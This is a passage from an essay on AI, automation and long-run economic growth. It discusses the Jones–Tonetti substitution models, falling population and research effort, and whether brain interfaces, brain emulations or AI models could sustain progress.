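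This is a fair criticism of the 19%, but much less so of the simulations, which already let people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Reorganisation may still happen in jumps that a smooth model misses. *Workflows and Automation* points out that doing one task often makes a worker better at related ones. A lawyer who reads the documents herself argues the case better, so she may keep reading them even when software could. Automating the first few tasks in such a group achieves little, and most of the gain comes from automating the rest. Small gains from AI so far would then be a poor guide to later ones.

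Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in the model a single stock of ideas improves every task at once, although firms have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks. But firms have had the same reasons since 1950, and the measured pace of automation already includes whatever they achieved. His harder objection to answer is that if AI systems can do a job much as an employee would, companies can add digital workers as fast as they can add chips, and slowly improving human labour no longer holds back that part of the economy. He concedes that proposing such extensions is far easier than modelling them.

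The most direct challenge, about timing, comes from the blogger at Bayesian Investor, who expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. The fastest scenario in Jones's recent talks reaches 13% by then. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many different tasks. On this view σ hardly matters, because the remaining weak links will be constraints such as energy supply, and slow human improvement will no longer limit growth.

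The pace of automation matters a great deal. At the historical rate for private business, the tasks left to people halve in about 40 years. They halve in about 17 years at the computer industry's rate, and would halve in about three if machines took over a fifth of the remaining tasks every year. Jones replies that new technologies take decades to spread because firms have to redesign factories and offices around them. Driverless cars completed a long desert race in 2005, but more than 20 years later most cars still have drivers. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas now spread less between firms, which would add to the delay if they are right. Driverless cars are a reasonable guide to how fast robots will spread, but a weaker one for software, which companies can copy to millions of users in a day.

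Critics also question whether σ is so low, particularly over long periods, when people can find new ways of doing things. Tadepalli notes that other models of AI and growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67. Jones and Tonetti took 0.3 from a review of studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. They argue that such estimates are, if anything, too high for their purpose, because they include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, which the model counts separately. The model also treats a new method, such as using a tractor in place of an ox, as higher productivity in an old task. It therefore already counts much of what makes substitution easier in the long run, but as automation or higher productivity rather than a higher σ.

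The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued that σ is far above 1 between work that people can do remotely and work that they can't. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that an average σ for today's economy can't rule out a bottleneck. Companies easily replaced many meetings with video calls, but video calls haven't replaced plumbers. If the easy substitutions come first, σ could be high now and fall as AI uses them up.

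The critics don't dispute that the last weak links matter, and Jones and Tonetti don't rule out a growth explosion. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of models. In a 2025 talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones said he found the case that AI will be different from earlier technologies persuasive over 25 years, though not necessarily over five. The slow simulation looks too slow if AI keeps taking over cognitive work at the pace of 2026. The fast one assumes that care homes and building sites will automate as quickly as chip factories, and there is little sign of that yet.

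### Where human slowness costs most

In this kind of model, a small improvement in any input raises output in proportion to the input's share of income. Making software 1% better adds about 0.02% to output. Making people 1% more productive at their remaining tasks adds about 0.6%, because labour earns nearly 60% of business income. If machines became extremely productive at every task except a few that only people could do, labour's share would approach 100%, and making people 1% more productive would add nearly 1% to output.

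Human slowness therefore limits progress more as machines get faster, as long as some essential tasks can't be handed over to machines. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. When the inversion took a week, an hour spent choosing the matrix added little to the total time, but now that hour is nearly all of it.

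Faster thinking would help with only some of the tasks that might stay with people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that machines may not do for decades include negotiating a delicate business deal, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night. A negotiator who thought ten times as fast might reach a better deal sooner. But a nurse caring for the patient would still have to stay until morning, and the kindergarten class would still last the whole school day. Jobs like these require a person to be present, so society could get more of this work done only by having more people do it or by accepting machines in their place.

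## Whether continued progress needs faster or nonbiological minds

The best case for needing nonbiological minds starts from the limited supply of human researchers. If people have to do at least part of all research, the pace of progress depends on how many people there are to do it. Technology's steady growth rate is λn/β, so research effort has to keep growing to sustain it. That effort has grown by about 4% a year, but brains don't get faster, and the world's population will probably stop growing this century.

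### Ideas from a shrinking population

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It puts the chance of a peak before 2100 at 80%, up from about 30% in the UN's estimate a decade earlier. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They calculate that women now have at most 2.19 children on average, just under the 2.20 needed to keep the population stable. The gap is within measurement error, but they found fertility falling in 219 of 236 countries and territories. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), adds that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back up to 2.1.

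Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, models how a permanent decline in population would affect technology. He assumes that ideas come only from people, that research effort shrinks as fast as the population, and that nobody forgets earlier discoveries.

In Romer's version of the idea production function, where ideas don't get harder to find, growth falls in step with the population. If technology grows by 1% this year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, growth will be 0.99% next year, 0.98% the year after, and so on. These shrinking gains add up to a finite total, and technology never gets beyond 2.7 times its starting level. If ideas do get harder to find, the limit is

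final level / starting level = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate when the decline begins and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology stops at 1.6 times its starting level. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. A population that is small but stable would not have this problem. Its technology would keep improving without limit, though more and more slowly.

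Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) describes a more realistic decline, a United Nations scenario with low birth rates in which the population falls from 8.9 billion in 2053 to 7.0 billion in 2100, or about 0.5% a year. If technology is growing at 1.3% a year when such a decline starts, and β is 3.1, technology eventually becomes about twice as good as it was at the start. After the first century it is 1.6 times as good, compared with 1.7 times if research effort had stayed constant. Most of the slowdown in that century therefore happens because effort stops growing, and the decline in effort matters mainly later.

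The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar total in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which has doubled about every 24 years and might start to shrink in 30 years. He expects another 60 to 90 years' worth of innovation at the present pace, depending on how far fertility falls, and then a pause of perhaps several centuries unless cheap human-level AI arrives first. Jones's formula gives about 55 years' worth of progress after a 0.5% decline begins, or 85 years' worth including 30 years of normal growth beforehand.

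Jones also considers families who choose how many children to have. Parents don't take into account the ideas their children might contribute, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this with subsidies, but in his main example it has to act before productivity growth falls to about 0.1% a year. After that, each person has so much knowledge that the ideas of extra children add too little, and even the best policy leads to an Empty Planet. With the values used above, growth would take about 170 years to fall that far.

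Jones says his results aren't a forecast. AI might take over the search for ideas, medicine might reduce death rates to almost nothing, or groups that have many children might become the majority.

### What falling birth rates have done so far

Since 1950, however, countries with lower birth rates have become more productive, according to an MIT summary of *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, a 2026 paper by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott. One fewer birth per 100 people each year was associated with about 22% more output per working-age adult after 40 years and 29% more after 60 years. Acemoglu and his colleagues think firms responded to a shortage of young workers by developing and buying labour-saving machines.

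They tested this with deaths in the Second World War. Military deaths were mostly of young men and left an older workforce, while civilian deaths left a smaller population of about the same average age. Countries with more military deaths later had higher output per person, and countries with more civilian deaths had lower output. Jones's model would predict the second result, although places where many civilians died had usually suffered more destruction too.

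These findings don't refute Jones, because a country with few children can use ideas from the rest of the world, which wouldn't be an option if the whole world's population shrank. But they suggest that a shortage of people encourages firms to replace them with machines, which is how Jones thinks the world might avoid stagnation.

### How far people alone could go

Research effort can grow for a long time after the population stops growing. The world had about 1,244 researchers per million people in 2019, compared with 4,461 in North America and Western Europe, according to ALECSO's *number of researchers per million inhabitants by region*. Denmark had 8,066 in 2018, the highest figure in IndexMundi's *Researchers in R&D (per million people)*.

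A change that multiplies research effort by a factor s can sustain 4% annual growth in that effort for (ln s)/0.04 years. The table applies this formula to the main ways of getting more research out of human brains.

| Source of extra effort | Multiplies effort by | Years of growth at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| World population grows from 8.2 to 10.3 billion | 1.3 | 6 |
| The world matches North America and Western Europe in researchers per person | 3.6 | 32 |
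| The world then matches Denmark | 1.8 | 15 |
| Women become inventors as often as men | 1.8 | 14 |
| Each researcher achieves twice as much | 2 | 17 |

Together these would last about 84 years. The first row matters least, since the total would drop by only about ten years if the population instead fell to 7.0 billion by 2100. This century, the number of people who get the chance to do research matters far more than the number of births.

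The second row mostly represents unused talent in poorer countries. The number of researchers worldwide rose by 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, to 8.8 million, according to a UNESCO study reported by Science|Business. At that pace, the world would need nearly 60 years to reach Denmark's level. The fourth row assumes that women make up 12% of inventors everywhere, roughly their share in the United States in 2016. It partly overlaps with the rows above it, since many of the new researchers would be women.

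The last row is a guess about what better training, better institutions or cognitive enhancement might achieve. A commenter on Hanson's post thinks that innovators with much better support could produce more than they do now even if the world had a tenth as many people. That would require at least a tenfold gain per person, equivalent to about 57 years of growth, but he gives no evidence that institutions could improve that much.

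Training has a more definite limit. Jones uses a model in which existing skill helps people acquire more to ask whether better-educated people could make up for fewer people. Skill levels off if this effect has diminishing returns and explodes if it has increasing returns. It grows steadily forever only in the case exactly between the two, and then each generation must gain more skill, in absolute terms, than the last from the same 16 years of school. Jones knows of no data that show this.

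Cognitive enhancement would also have to keep improving. Sustaining 4% growth without more researchers would require each generation to produce more than three times as much research per person as the generation born 30 years earlier. Existing stimulants mostly help tired people stay alert. Genetic selection of embryos would work slowly, because a child born in 2027 probably wouldn't begin a research career before the 2050s.

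Human effort therefore seems able to sustain the old pace for several more decades, and perhaps for most of a century, but not indefinitely. Even if the share of people who are researchers kept growing until it included everyone on Earth, that growth would end after about 170 years.

### More machine minds or faster ones

Limited population growth is a reason to want nonbiological researchers, but not necessarily fast ones. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that people can have only a limited number of children, so growth that depends on human researchers can't be much faster than population growth. If the population doubled every 25 years and the share of researchers stayed constant, technology would grow by about 0.9% a year with λ = 1 and β = 3.1. People can make as many copies of a machine researcher as they have the hardware to run.

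If machine researchers thought at human speed and their growing number raised total research effort by 4% a year, the world would have the equivalent of about 480 million researchers after a century, compared with 8.8 million in 2018. Duplication would waste much of their work, as it has wasted human work, but estimates of β already account for this. As long as λ stays the same, growth in headcount brings the same progress as before.

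Continued progress would require faster thinking if λ falls as the workforce grows, or if research effort reaches a ceiling of the kind Trammell describes. Hundreds of millions of researchers may not find enough useful work to do in parallel. At that point, only faster thinkers could raise research effort further, and only in work that doesn't have to wait for experiments.

Long chains of reasoning are a less obvious problem. Suppose a theory requires 300 working years of thought, with each step building on the last. Successive generations could still complete it, as long as each new thinker could learn the earlier steps. A machine that thought at human speed but worked day and night would need about 70 years, because it would work about four times as many hours a week. In such cases, faster thinking would bring the discovery sooner but isn't necessary to make it.

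### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface reads or stimulates brain activity through electrodes. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, hopes to increase the flow of information between people and machines enough for people to work closely with AI. The plan assumes that the brain processes information faster than people can convey it by speaking or using their hands.

Jiang objects that the hands may not be what limits the speed of communication. An implant with more electrodes can record far more brain activity without giving the person more to say, because she still has to form each thought, choose it over the alternatives and accept it as what she means. Implants that decode speech already have to distinguish the words a person wants to say from those she is reading silently or chooses to keep to herself. The more such activity an implant records, the more of the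 effort goes into sorting it. Zheng and Meister half-jokingly predict that an advanced Neuralink would let people communicate about as fast as they can by phone.

The possible time saving in research also looks small. An author who writes a thousand words in an eight-hour day could type them in about eight minutes at an expert typist's speed, so an interface that transferred finished sentences instantly would save her less than 2% of the day.

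Interfaces could do much more only if the brain contained a stream of finished thoughts that ran far faster than speech. Jiang doesn't rule this out, but doubts that a brain that evolved to control a slow body has one.

Sending information into the brain might help more, because learning takes up much of a researcher's life. Jiang thinks that implants could speed up practice but not install a physical skill outright. A pianist's skill depends on her own hands, muscles and hearing, so copying her brain activity into somebody else wouldn't make that person a pianist. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts and theories into the brain. If it could replace an inventor's ten years of training, she would have 46 years for research instead of 36. The gain in working time equals only about six years of growth in research effort, though she could also master several fields.

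These doubts apply to healthy people. A person who can't speak or move may gain a great deal from an implant, because her output is the slow step.

### Emulated brains

Emulation would avoid the limits of living tissue by copying a brain into a computer. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes a future economy that runs on such copies, which he calls ems. He thinks emulation requires detailed enough scans, models of how each type of brain cell behaves, and cheap enough computers. Nobody would have to understand how intelligence works, since good enough copies of the parts should together behave like the original brain.

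Companies would choose a few hundred exceptionally productive people and copy them in huge numbers. Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a person, and the economy to double every month or so. He also thinks the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so a thousand ems at human speed would cost about as much as one em at a thousand times human speed.

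If λ is 0.4 and applies only to headcount, a thousand ems at human speed would do about 16 times as much useful thinking as one, while a single em running a thousand times as fast would do a thousand times as much. The fast em would be the better choice for a long proof. In a laboratory, it would wait 19 years of its own time for a week-long cell culture, so it would need many other projects to work on meanwhile.

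Scanning and modelling are far from what Hanson's emulations would require. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how the cells behave, such as how strongly each connection acts and how it changes as the animal learns. Emulation will work only if a scan can recover those details, or if they don't matter much.

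If emulation did work, it would be a surer source of research ability than AI, because the people copied would already be good researchers. But many copies of the same few hundred people would probably share blind spots, and an emulated person might not want to spend centuries of subjective time on somebody else's research programme.

### AI models

AI models are the only one of the three that already contributes noticeably to research. The cheapest way to expand the research they do is usually to run more copies at ordinary speed rather than to make each copy faster, because a chip that has loaded part of a model from memory can use it for many copies at once.

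Keeping research effort growing at 4% a year would not take a dramatic contribution at first, since the first year would require the equivalent of about 350,000 extra researchers. If all scientists saved 15% of their working time, the average reported in Codreanu and colleagues' survey, and spent all of it on research, they would supply about four years of growth.

The harder requirement is that AI keeps taking over more of the work. Suppose research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does 90% of them in unlimited amounts. The human researchers could all move to the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much research. That increase again equals 57 years of growth in research effort, after which a shortage of people would once more limit research.

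The share of tasks that only people can do would have to halve every 17 years to keep research effort growing at 4% a year with a constant number of people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the computer industry has automated its tasks at about that rate, and American private business as a whole less than half as fast. AI research and mathematics are being automated much faster than either. Clinical work and animal experiments are not being automated that quickly, and AI agents have done badly at judging which ideas are worth pursuing in open-ended research. If people kept even a small, fixed set of research tasks forever, AI would only postpone Jones's problem.

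### Kurzweil's ceiling and Deutsch's reply

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that machines will eventually do nearly all thinking because of the brain's limits. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion people perform about 10²⁶. He argues that this total will barely change while the capacity of machines grows exponentially. He predicts that by 2045 the nonbiological intelligence created each year will be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

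He is right that the total is nearly fixed, but only about one person in 800 works as a researcher, so human research is far below that limit. His argument also requires calculations per second to turn into discoveries. If a billionfold increase in calculation increased research effort a billionfold, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology would become about 800 times better. Human effort growing at 4% a year would take about 520 years to match that, if it could grow that long. The gain would be extraordinary but far smaller than the increase in calculation, and it would be smaller still if experiments or human tasks held research back.

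The physicist David Deutsch denies that biology sets any limit on what people can understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he compares people to universal computers, which can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. He thinks people are universal in a similar way because they can create any kind of explanation, including kinds that evolution never prepared them for, and so can understand anything that can be explained. In his view, an AI might understand something sooner, but only because it has more speed or memory, and people can add to their own with writing and computers.

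Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence, which could do intellectual work that people can't do at all, directly conflicts with Deutsch's view. One objection to Deutsch is that a person can carry out every step of a process without understanding it. A patient clerk with enough paper could perform all of an AI model's calculations and write down its correct answer without knowing what the answer meant. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that people can always rearrange an explanation into pieces they can understand, and the universality of computers doesn't prove that.

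Deutsch also concedes a good deal by making an exception for speed and memory. At 10 bits per second, a person would need more than ten lifetimes to absorb a 40-gigabyte explanation. A tool would have to shorten it or do part of the reasoning for them, and a tool that reasons is a nonbiological mind in the sense used here. Deutsch could therefore be right that people can understand anything that can be explained, and Kurzweil could still be right that machines will make most discoveries.

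The proof of the Riemann hypothesis will be an early test of Deutsch's claim, because a machine largely found it and no person fully understands it yet. Deutsch's position will look much weaker if mathematicians still can't work out the argument after decades of trying with AI's help.
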